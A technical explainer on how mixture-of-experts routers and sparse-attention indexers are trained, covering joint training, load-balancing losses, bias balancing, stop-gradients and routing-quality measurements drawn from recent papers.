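# Structural separations for training internal selectors: stop-gradients, held-out objectives and frozen gates

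## Internal selectors and how their training can go wrong

Many machine-learning systems contain a selector, a part that chooses among other learned parts, called components. In a large language model, a router may send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many specialised sub-networks. An indexer picks which earlier tokens an attention layer may read. Systems that look up documents before answering often have a reranker that picks the documents.

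Selectors save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for each token, because the router in each layer picks 8 of 128 sub-networks.

Engineers usually train the selector and the components together on one loss, a number that measures how badly the whole system did. In this joint training, backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and training then adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well enough that few people check the selector's choices. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has mostly accepted good downstream performance as evidence of good routing. But the loss measures only the system's output, not the choice itself. A selector can therefore settle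 on a score that usually, but not always, matches what helps.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

The best-studied selector is the router in a mixture-of-experts layer. The idea of using a gating network to combine a set of "expert" networks is decades old. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it sparse, so that a layer can have thousands of experts but run only a few on each input. They trained the gating network and the experts jointly by backpropagation.

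A token reaches the layer as a vector $h$. The router, in current models usually a single matrix, multiplies $h$ to give one score $z_i$ per expert. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-$k$ selection) and runs only those. Call that set $S$. A softmax turns their scores into positive gate weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

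$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(h),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}}.$$

The router's score determines whether an expert runs and, if it does, how much its output counts. Joint training gives the router a far more direct signal about how to weight the outputs than about which experts to run.

### What the loss teaches the router

This is because a tiny change in the scores almost never changes which $k$ are highest. The membership of $S$ therefore contributes zero to the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to a score, except at ties, where the derivative doesn't exist. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) writes out both paths from score to output, one through the gate weights and one through the choice of set, and notes that conventional training drops the path through the choice.

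That leaves the gate weights. The loss responds to $g_i$ at the rate $\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot E_i$, and the softmax gives $\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}=g_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-g_j)$. Multiplying the two and summing over the selected experts yields

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot(E_j-y)\quad\text{for } j\in S,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=0\quad\text{for } j\notin S.$$

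Yoon and colleagues give the same formula. Under it, a selected expert's score goes up if moving the output from the current mixture towards that expert's own output would lower the loss. This compares the experts that ran with one another.

Take a layer with a single number as output, a target of 1, and half the squared error as the loss. The router has picked experts 1 and 2, which output 0.8 and 0.2, with gate weights of one half each. Then $y=0.5$, the loss is $\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$, and $\partial L/\partial y=-0.5$. The score gradients are

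$$0.5\times(-0.5)\times(0.8-0.5)=-0.075,\qquad 0.5\times(-0.5)\times(0.2-0.5)=+0.075.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so expert 1's score rises and expert 2's falls, which is right as far as it goes.

Suppose expert 3, which the router did not select, would have output exactly 1.0. Its score gets no training signal, even though equal gates on experts 1 and 3 would have given $y=0.9$ and a loss of 0.005. Reweighting experts 1 and 2 can only reduce the loss to 0.02, by putting all the weight on expert 1.

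The selector may still choose expert 3 eventually, if expert 2's score falls far enough. But it would choose whichever expert ranked next, even an expert 4 with a useless output.

Meanwhile, the experts are also training, and in this example the loss pushes the outputs of experts 1 and 2 upwards (the gradient on each is $0.5\times(-0.5)=-0.25$). After enough steps, these two may reach the target by themselves, bringing the loss to zero although the router has learned nothing about expert 3. Low loss after joint training can therefore mean either that the router selected the right experts or that training adjusted the selected experts to fit the target.

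Some models, including the one in *ProbMoE*'s equations, take the softmax over all the experts before selecting $k$ of them. An unselected expert's score then gets a gradient because it is in the softmax's denominator. That gradient is $-g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot y$, where $g_j$ is now the expert's weight in the full softmax, and it doesn't include the unselected expert's output. If the softmax is taken over only the selected experts and $k=1$, the gate weight is always one, so even the selected expert's score gets no gradient. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) omits the softmax in that case for this reason.

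### Selection regret and proxy selection

The gap in the example has a size. Selection regret is the loss under the chosen selection minus the loss under the best alternative of equal cost, with everything else fixed:

$$R(S)=L(S)-\min_{|S'|=|S|}L(S').$$

With equal gates, the three possible pairs give losses of 0.125 (experts 1 and 2), 0.08 (2 and 3) and 0.005 (1 and 3), so the regret is 0.12. Nobody can compute this exactly in a real model, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts from 128, and running the alternatives would require the computation that sparse layers are meant to avoid. Yoon and colleagues measured misrouting in trained models by comparing each choice with a sample of alternatives.

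Proxy selection is choosing components by a score that correlates with their effect on the external objective (the loss or reward by which people judge the whole system) but doesn't always match it. Regret alone does not establish proxy selection, because a router might also choose badly if it is noisy or if one matrix cannot express the right rule. The proxy selection hypothesis is more specific. It holds that the score tracks an identifiable property, and that regret is concentrated where that property diverges from usefulness. Papers on routing mostly report loss, stability and how evenly the experts share the work, so conclusions about proxy selection usually require further inference.

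### Where the proxies come from

The most basic source is alternatives that never ran, as in the worked example. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) follows the gradient one step further back, from the scores to the router's matrix, which has one row per expert. When an expert runs, the task loss moves its row along the direction of the token's vector $h$. When it doesn't run, that token contributes nothing to its row. Each row thus builds up a weighted sum of the tokens its expert has handled, so a high score partly reflects a new token's resemblance to those tokens. Calling this resemblance a proxy goes beyond the paper's claims, but it fits the definition. Resemblance ought to predict usefulness, since the expert trained on those earlier tokens, but it is little evidence of whether another expert would have done better.

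Joint training can recover some of the missing signal. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, separate "what to select" from "how to weigh". Their selector draws its set at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, and training makes a set more probable if its loss is below the average of the other examples in the batch. In the example above, the router would sometimes draw experts 1 and 3, get a loss of 0.005, and become more likely to draw them again. The gradient term from these draws is noisy because each draw tests only one set. Gong and colleagues therefore shrink the term by a factor between 0 and 1, and report selection accuracy more than 20% better than earlier methods that omit or approximate it. Training that separates the selector from the components should therefore be compared with improved joint training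 as well as ordinary joint training.

Auxiliary losses are another source, and here engineers put the proxy in on purpose. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to converge on the same few experts: favoured experts train faster, which makes the router favour them more. The usual cure is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. In its common form it is

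$$L_{\text{balance}}=\lambda N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of assignments that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it (from a softmax over all experts), and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Training treats $f_i$ as a constant. For one token with router probabilities $p$, the gradient on score $j$ is then proportional to $p_j\left(f_j-\sum_i p_i f_i\right)$. This has the same shape as the task gradient, with the expert's load standing where its output used to be. If expert 3 has been idle, its score rises, and it would rise exactly as much if expert 3 output nonsense.

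The balancing term also acts on every row of the router's matrix for every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed in the balancing rule. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows (1 means the same direction) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the auxiliary losses and 0.13 to 0.32 without them. A router distinguishes between experts less well when its rows point in the same direction. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a larger $\lambda$ can harm the main task when balancing conflicts with specialisation.

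The model without auxiliary losses instead added a bias to each expert's score, for ranking only. The bias rises when the expert is underused and falls when it is overused. No balancing gradient reaches the router, but load still affects which experts are picked, so the proxy now acts through the ranking rule instead of the loss.

The remaining source is components that are scored on the same data they were fitted to. Suppose one expert has memorised its training examples and another has learned a rule that is slightly worse on those examples but much better on new ones. A selector that learns from the training loss will favour the memoriser. This matters less when a model sees each document only once, because its experts are then scored on roughly fresh text. Repeating data removes that protection. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to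 repeated data, which makes the concern more pressing, but it is an inference that this overfitting also misleads the router.

### How far this resembles a learned optimiser

A similar problem appears in the AI safety literature. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training checks only the results, so this internal objective may be a proxy for the intended one. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach red things instead, and this would go unnoticed until it was put in a maze with blue doors.

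A linear router and the optimisers Hubinger and colleagues describe share a learned criterion that the training signal does not separate from the intended one, but they have little else in common. The router is far simpler. It multiplies a vector by a matrix, without planning or trying out any expert before ranking them all. The closest match in their paper is "hard-coded optimization", where programmers build in the search and training supplies only the objective. Top-$k$ selection is such a search, over a short list of numbers.

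*Selection vs Control*, a reply to their work on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes processes that can evaluate any option from processes that get full feedback only on the one path they take. This distinction fits routers better. A selector in joint training belongs to the second group, despite its name.

### Four separations

The alternative to joint training is to train the selector on a separate signal or not to train it at all. These designs fall into four groups, though some combine two.

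| Separation | Signals that reach the selector | Signals that reach the components |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Only the losses the designer leaves connected, often one of its own | The task loss; the selector's own loss is blocked |
| Held-out objective | The task loss on data the components did not train on | The task loss on the training data |
| Separate labels | Error against targets for the choice itself | The task loss, through whichever components run |
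| Fixed or frozen selection | None, or none after the freeze | The task loss, on whatever inputs the rule assigns |

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged and blocks the training signal from flowing back through it. JAX, a widely used numerical library, defines its version as the identity function and treats the result as a constant in differentiation. In the worked example, a stop-gradient on the gate weights sets the two score gradients of −0.075 and +0.075 to zero, while experts 1 and 2 still receive their −0.25 each. If it is on the router's input instead, the router still learns but can no longer change the representation it reads. Placement is therefore the main design choice. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) varies this choice experimentally, letting gradients from diversity terms reach the routers in some runs and not in others.

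A system that contains a stop-gradient may have no single loss that training descends. *Smooth markets* (2020) gives the example $f(w)=w_1\cdot\mathrm{sg}(w_2)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Automatic differentiation returns $(w_2-\epsilon w_1,\,-\epsilon w_2)$. No ordinary function has that gradient, because its two mixed second derivatives would be 1 and 0, and they have to be equal. Showing that training such a system settles somewhere useful therefore requires a separate argument. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) gives one for the learning of flow maps, a technique from generative modelling.

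A stop-gradient also leaves open what the selector should learn from. With a held-out objective, it learns from the task loss on fresh data, as when architecture gates are trained on validation loss. This deals with components that have memorised their training set, but held-out data, like any other data, gives no information about a component that never runs. Separate labels can cover the components that did not run, if whoever makes the labels can rank those components. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, get their labels, which are target routes, from the internal representations of a pretrained network without experts. A selector trained on separate labels is only as good as those labels, which can themselves be proxies.

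When a fixed rule does the selecting, such as one that assigns experts by a hash of the token, there is no trained selector that could learn a proxy. A frozen selector keeps whatever it learned before it was frozen. In both cases the components keep training on the inputs they receive, and any pressure towards a proxy can still affect them.

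## What jointly trained routers learn to select

The case for separating a router from its experts depends on what joint training already achieves. Ahrac and colleagues worked out what a jointly trained router's scores come to measure, and found that they follow a sensible rule. Yoon and colleagues compared the choices such scores produce with alternatives that use the same amount of compute. The choices look good on easy tokens and close to random on hard ones, though part of this pattern comes from judging them in hindsight.

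### Geometric coupling

Ahrac and colleagues' main finding is that an expert's own input weights build up a weighted sum of the tokens it has handled, just as its router row does. In most current models an expert computes

$$E_i(h)=W_i^{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_i^{\text{up}}h\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The token's vector $h$ enters through the rows of $W_i^{\text{gate}}$ and $W_i^{\text{up}}$. Each such row $u_{i,k}$ takes an inner product with $h$, and so does the router's row $r_i$. The derivative of $u\cdot h$ with respect to $u$ is $h$ itself, so for every expert that ran, the chain rule gives

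$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}=\gamma_i\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{i,k}}=\delta_{i,k}\,h.$$

Both updates are zero for an expert that did not run. The number $\gamma_i$ measures how the loss responds to the expert's score, and $\delta_{i,k}$ measures how it responds to a single neuron. The two numbers differ, but both updates lie along $h$. After many tokens, the router row and the expert's input weights are different weighted sums of the same list of vectors. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

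Suppose an expert has mostly processed computer code. Its router row and its neurons have both moved along directions that are common in code, so a new line of code gets a high score and also activates the expert's neurons. The score therefore predicts how strongly the expert will respond.

The derivation is exact for plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately and so changes the direction of the update. Ahrac and colleagues accept that with AdamW, shared histories make alignment likely but don't guarantee it, so alignment has to be measured.

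They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and followed it from initialisation to about 94 billion tokens. The correlation between an expert's score and the activity of its gate neurons rose early and then partly declined, but it stayed above the correlation they got by pairing router rows with the wrong experts. In three public models (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the selected experts with higher scores reacted more strongly. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. In OLMoE the selected experts reacted more strongly in every layer, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the difference appeared only in the gate neurons, and in DeepSeek-V4-Flash only in the up neurons.

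A further experiment removed the router's direction from the input of the selected experts, one OLMoE layer at a time, while leaving the selection and the gate weights unchanged. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing 32 control directions. So the experts use the information the router selects on.

The router score still does not measure usefulness, because an expert can react strongly and push the output the wrong way. Li (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, tested this directly by taking the eight experts that OLMoE's router had selected for a token, putting all of the gate weight on each in turn, and recording the loss. The expert with the highest router score gave the lowest loss of the eight in 17.2% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. The average rank correlation between score and usefulness was 0.030. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where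 six experts run and chance is 16.7%, the highest-scoring expert was best in 12.5% of cases on one set of text and 16.7% on another, though each set had only 24 examples.

This is a harsh test, since putting all the weight on one expert takes the layer far from the mixtures it trained with. The result is still surprising, because joint training gives the router a direct signal only about how to weight the selected experts. Li points out that the selected set may be good even if the ranking within it is not.

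In contrast to Ahrac and colleagues' finding, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, argue that nothing in standard training requires the router's decisions to match what the experts can do. They feed each router row, with a little noise, through all the experts as if it were a token. They then penalise the model whenever a row produces a stronger reaction in another expert than in its own, or an expert reacts more strongly to another row than to its own. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 63.5% to 64.6%, and on TriviaQA from 47.2% to 49.1%. The two papers are compatible if joint training couples routers and experts only loosely. But because Lv and colleagues' method tightens the link between router score and expert reaction, their gains don't show that reaction is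 the right basis for selection.

### What the load-balancing loss does to router rows

Coupling depends on each row receiving updates only from its own expert's tokens. The load-balancing loss breaks this condition because it updates every row on every token. Since the vectors in a layer don't average to zero, Ahrac and colleagues predicted that the rows would gain a common direction and become more alike.

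They compared two one-billion-parameter models with the same architecture (nine expert layers, each sending a token to 6 of 64 experts), initial weights and 50 billion training tokens. The mean similarity between rows in the first, middle and last expert layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in the model trained with the auxiliary losses, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the model balanced by bias only.

The effect is large, but the load-balancing loss may not be the whole cause. The same run also included a router z-loss, the square of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which keeps scores from growing too large. Its gradient on score $j$ is $2p_j\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which has the same sign for every expert and so pushes all the rows the same way along $h$. The balancing gradients on one token sum to zero over the experts, so plain gradient descent on the balancing loss would raise some rows, lower others and leave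 their average unchanged. AdamW breaks the exact cancellation, but the z-loss is still an obvious candidate for the cause of the common direction. This is an inference from the formulas, and a run with the balancing loss alone would settle it.

The harm from similar rows is also easy to overestimate. A component that all rows share adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so only the differences between rows matter. Two rows of length 1 are 1.28 apart at a cosine of 0.18 and 0.86 apart at 0.63, so the router loses about a third of its contrast if the rows keep their length, and less if they grow. The language-modelling results are consistent with modest harm. Training perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 15.09 with the auxiliary losses and 15.01 without them.

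### Balancing by a bias

The model without auxiliary losses used a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i+b_i$, where $s_i$ is the router's score after its activation function, but it weights their outputs by $s_i$ alone. After each batch, a counter compares the number of tokens $c_i$ that expert $i$ received with the average $\bar c$, and moves the bias by a fixed step:

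$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c-c_i),\qquad u=0.001.$$

If expert A scores 0.62 and expert B 0.58, biases of −0.03 and +0.03 make B run instead of A. B's output is still weighted by 0.58. The bias update uses the previous batch because counting the current sequence would let later tokens influence the routing of earlier ones.

The bias is itself a small separation, because it gives load control its own parameters and update rule, and the router's matrix trains only on the language loss. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove what they call interference gradients, the part of the training signal that balances load but works against language modelling. In their one-billion-parameter model, validation perplexity was 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with an auxiliary loss. The busiest expert received 4% more tokens than average with the bias and 72% more with the auxiliary loss. At three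 billion parameters, the perplexities were 7.92 and 7.97, respectively.

Load still affects the router indirectly, because the choice of experts determines which tokens update which rows. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes what the bias has to cancel. Let $c$ now be the mean input of a batch. Each score before activation is then the sum of $r_i\cdot c$, which is the same for every token, and $r_i\cdot(h-c)$, which depends on the token. Differences in $r_i\cdot c$ between experts create a preference that all tokens share. If the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another on every token, the two get equal loads only when the first one's bias is about 0.1 lower. A bias that did only this would improve the selector by removing a preference that carries no information about any particular token.

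How much of the gain comes from removing the gradients is doubtful. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, noticed that training software usually computes the load-balancing loss within a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one device holds. If those sequences are all code, the loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts, which prevents any of them from specialising in it. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of sequences over which they balanced:

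| Balancing method | Balanced over 4 sequences | Balanced over 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| Bias | 8.521 | 8.080 |

The figures are average perplexities of a model with 3.4 billion parameters. At equal scope, the loss did slightly better than the bias. A random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, gave 8.041, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text, not its amount. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) compared four balancing methods in 98 configurations of a small model and also found that scope matters far more than method.

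Engineers combine the two methods. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use the bias and add a small balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within each sequence. Ahrac and colleagues tried a similar combination and found almost no difference in perplexity (15.03 versus 15.01).

### A router without gradients

If router rows mostly summarise the tokens their experts have handled, it should be possible to compute those summaries directly instead of training them. Ahrac and colleagues did this with a version of K-means, a standard clustering method. Each expert has a centroid, a running average of the vectors routed to it. At each step the centroid keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the average of the new tokens. The router adds a balancing bias to each token's cosine similarity with each centroid, as in Wang and colleagues' method, and sends the token to the experts with the highest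 totals. The router has no trainable parameters, and no gradient reaches its choices.

| Router | Training perplexity | Perplexity on C4 web text | Excess load of busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, auxiliary losses | 15.09 | 20.54 | 52.6% |
| Learned, bias only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| K-means | 15.40 | 21.01 | 3.7% |

The K-means router balanced the load best but raised training perplexity by 2.6%. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that centroid tracking is a substantial part of what learned routers do.

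The gap may also be small because many routing rules would do almost as well. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router in one layer of a trained model at a time with a uniformly random choice, and averaged the results over the layers in the deeper half. Accuracy over five tasks fell only from 73.0% to 72.1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and by 1.2 and 1.6 points in two other models. This test isn't directly comparable with the K-means result, because the other layers could compensate for the random one, whereas the K-means router controlled every expert layer throughout training. Both results are reasons not to infer much from an average.

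Compared with the bias-only router, the K-means router's loss was 0.061 nats higher on the rarest tenth of target tokens and no higher on the most frequent ones. It was 0.044 nats higher where the sixth and seventh experts had nearly the same score, and 0.016 higher where their scores were furthest apart. The K-means router selects experts by an explicit proxy, similarity to past tokens, and its extra loss is largest on the inputs that past tokens describe worst. The proxy selection hypothesis predicts this pattern, but this router was built to use the proxy. When Ahrac and colleagues sorted tokens by the same score gap in the learned routers, the difference between the smallest and largest gaps was only 0.005 nats, compared with 0.027 for K-means.

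### Comparing routes with the ones not taken

Nobody knows the right route for ordinary text, so Falke and colleagues built training data in which a good one is known, using Wikipedia articles in eight languages that each have a different script. Their reference router reserves four of 32 experts for each language, but applies this rule only to the half of the tokens most typical of their language and leaves the rest to learned routing. It reached a lower loss than every fully learned router they tried. Applying the rule to all tokens gave the worst result, since digits and names don't belong to any one language. So joint training had missed a better arrangement that was simple enough to write down. Because the experts also trained under the reference routing, the result doesn't show how often a finished router picks the wrong experts.

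Yoon and colleagues measured that in four trained models. They had each model solve competition mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with correct answers. For each token at a given layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores, added random noise to those scores and kept the top $k$, which gives an alternative route that uses the same amount of compute. They drew 32 such routes, swapped each in with recomputed gate weights, and ran the rest of the model unchanged. They counted a route as good if the model then gave a high probability to the token that came next in the correct solution.

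They sorted tokens by the average probability over the alternatives: confident above 90%, ambiguous from 50% to 90%, and fragile at 50% or below. With 33 routes in the comparison, a router that chose blindly would have the best one about 3% of the time. At the final expert layer they found:

| Model | Standard route best, confident tokens | Standard route best, fragile tokens | Fragile tokens: probability under standard route | Fragile tokens: probability under best route |
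|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.9% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.6% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 43.0% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 78.7% of tokens were confident and 6.9% were fragile. The high score on confident tokens means little, because the standard route gave 99.6% on them and the best route 99.8%. On fragile tokens, the gap between the two routes was 20.4 percentage points. This gap was smaller in earlier layers (11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in the middle), as expected if later layers can correct a poor choice.

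The standard route is probably just a typical one. It was the best route only 0.8% of the time, which is below chance, but on the same tokens it was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, somewhat above the 30% expected by chance. The low first figure therefore probably doesn't mean that the router avoids good routes. The standard route consists of the router's highest-scoring experts, while each noisy alternative departs from them differently, and these departures produce both the best and the worst routes. Yoon and colleagues also found that the standard route's probability stays close to the average over the alternatives. In effect, on a fragile token the standard route does about as well as a random draw from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. OLMoE is an exception, as its standard route gives a probability of 57.3% on tokens where the alternatives average at most 50%.

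### Why training does not score the other routes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "counterfactual blind spot", which the worked example with expert 3 illustrated. The language loss measures only the route that ran, and the balancing methods depend only on router probabilities and token counts.

Load balancing causes more experts to run, so over many batches the router is trained on the outputs of a wider range of experts. But it gives no information about which other route would have lowered the loss on a particular token. Yoon and colleagues note that routing settles early in training, after which the gradient mostly adjusts the existing pattern.

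Joint training can reduce the blind spot, and the random draws that Gong and colleagues use for this need only one term beyond the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sg}(\ell-b)\,\log\pi(S)+\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss under the sampled set $S$, $b$ the average loss of the other examples in the batch, and $\pi(S)$ the probability of drawing $S$. The stop-gradient turns the measured loss into a fixed weight, so that the term changes only the probability of the set. It does not separate the selector from the components, since both still learn from $\ell$. Gong and colleagues report lower perplexity than their baselines when training mixtures of experts from scratch. They also show that selection gets harder as the number of candidates grows.

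### How much of the gap a router could close

The 20-point gap is an upper estimate, because the comparison picks the best of 32 routes after seeing the answer. Suppose the routes' probabilities varied randomly around 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that no router could do better than luck. The best of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best route would average about 61%, almost exactly the figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Real routes share experts and are not independent, so the calculation shows only that a gap of this size can arise without bad routing.

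The measure has a similar weakness. On a fragile token, the model is often undecided between acceptable continuations, such as "so" and "hence". A route that favours the word that happened to come next scores higher without reasoning any better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the realised token was a matter of luck.

Experiments can partly test whether a selector could have chosen better, and Li's results are discouraging. Li trained an 810,000-parameter predictor to identify the most useful of the selected experts from the model's internal state. On new text, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.036 with the truth. A second predictor that saw the text that followed did no better. The first predictor had only 512 training examples, so a larger effort might succeed.

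Li then froze the router and all experts and trained a small module on the ordinary language loss. The module reweights the outputs of the selected experts after they have run. This lowered the loss by 0.194 nats on WikiText and 0.005 on C4, which were both in its training mix, and by 0.061 on Penn Treebank, which was not. Some of what the router misses can therefore be learned, at least by a module with access to the experts' outputs, which a router lacks because it has to choose experts before they run.

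### Retraining only the last router

Yoon and colleagues put their own diagnosis to the test by retraining the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, with everything else frozen. For each token with a loss above 0.1, the procedure samples alternative routes, runs them, and takes the one with the lowest loss as the preferred route $r^+$. The router's current choice is the rejected route $r^-$. If no alternative has a lower loss, the token is skipped. Let $d_j$ be the amount by which training has so far changed expert $j$'s score. The loss for the token then comes down to

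$$-\Delta\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{j\in r^+\setminus r^-}d_j-\sum_{j\in r^-\setminus r^+}d_j\right]\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in measured loss between the routes, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta=0.1$. Experts that belong to both routes cancel out. The update raises the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowers those found only in the worse one, by more when the difference was large. This gives the selector what joint training withholds, a measured loss for routes it did not take. Since the experts cannot change, any improvement has to come from the selection.

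The training data were about 2,200 correct solutions per model. Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, using pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is correct. The retrained models scored slightly higher than the originals at most values of $K$, and the confidence bands did not overlap over part of the range. Yoon and colleagues call this a minimal existence check and don't present it as a way to improve routing. The results may not support even that claim, because the bands reflect the random sampling of answers but not the choice of problems or chance variation in a single training run. The comparison is also with the original router, so some of the gain could come from additional training on correct solutions, regardless of the loss used.

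Yoon and colleagues ran the old and new routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B over the same solutions, so that differences in generated text would not affect the comparison. On fragile tokens, the new router chose the best route 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, and one of the five best routes 17.9% of the time, up from 11.2%. However, the probability that its chosen route gave to the correct next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best route widened from 19.2 to 21.9 percentage points.

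Part of the fall may come from tokens changing groups. The share of confident tokens rose from 73.2% to 74.5%, and if the easier fragile tokens moved up a group, the remaining ones would be harder on average. The mean probability weighted over all three groups barely changed, from about 89.6% to 89.8%. The new router may also make less typical choices, which would put them at both the top and the bottom of the ranking more often. Its results on confident tokens fit this explanation, as it chose the best route for 27.0% of them, down from 42.7%. Either way, direct training on measured route losses recovered very little of the 20 points.

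## Sparse-attention indexers trained behind a stop-gradient

An expert router learns from the language loss how to weight the experts it picks, because its scores also set their gate weights. The indexer in a sparse-attention layer usually gets no gradient from that loss, because its scores only determine which earlier tokens the layer reads and aren't used in the calculation after that. Engineers therefore train the indexer with a separate loss, and some large open models use a stop-gradient to prevent this loss from changing the rest of the network. The indexer selects inputs instead of experts, so the main model, which produces and reads those inputs, has the role that the experts have for a router.

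### Why models select tokens before attending

In an attention layer, each token $s$ has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector $v_s$. For each token $t$, the layer compares the query of $t$ with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the results into attention weights $p_{t,s}$ that sum to one, and outputs $\sum_s p_{t,s}v_s$. Several heads do this in parallel with different queries. The work for a text of $L$ tokens grows with $L^2$. At 128K tokens, the last token needs about 131,000 comparisons per head in every layer.

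Most of the resulting weights are close to zero. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) let each token in Qwen3-1.7B read only the 64 of 512 positions with the highest weights, and perplexity rose only from 11.52 to 11.57. But this test computed all the weights before discarding most of them, so it saved no computation. To do that, a model needs an indexer that runs before the attention layer and predicts, with little compute, which tokens will matter.

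The layer then attends only to $S_t$, the set of $k$ tokens with the highest index scores $I_{t,s}$. Within that set, the main queries and keys determine the attention weights. As in expert routing, the top-$k$ choice passes no gradient, so the language loss cannot train the index scores. Aquino-Michaels confirmed this in a model with 31 million parameters. Perplexity was 71.22 with a nominally trainable selector and 71.24 with a fixed random one.

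### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the best-known design in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It took a finished model with ordinary dense attention, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and added what it calls a lightning indexer to each attention layer. The index score is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right).$$

For each of its $H$ heads, the indexer computes a small query $q_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$ from the current token. It computes one small key $k_s$ from the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with $L^2$, but it has few heads and can run on 8-bit numbers. The computation in the main attention falls from order $L^2$ to order $Lk$.

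Training starts with a warm-up in which attention stays dense and everything except the indexer is frozen. For each token, DeepSeek adds up the main attention weights over all heads and rescales them to sum to one, which gives a target distribution $p_t$. The indexer learns to match it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}^{I}=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\right),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The warm-up takes 1,000 steps of 16 sequences with 128K tokens each, or 2.1 billion tokens.

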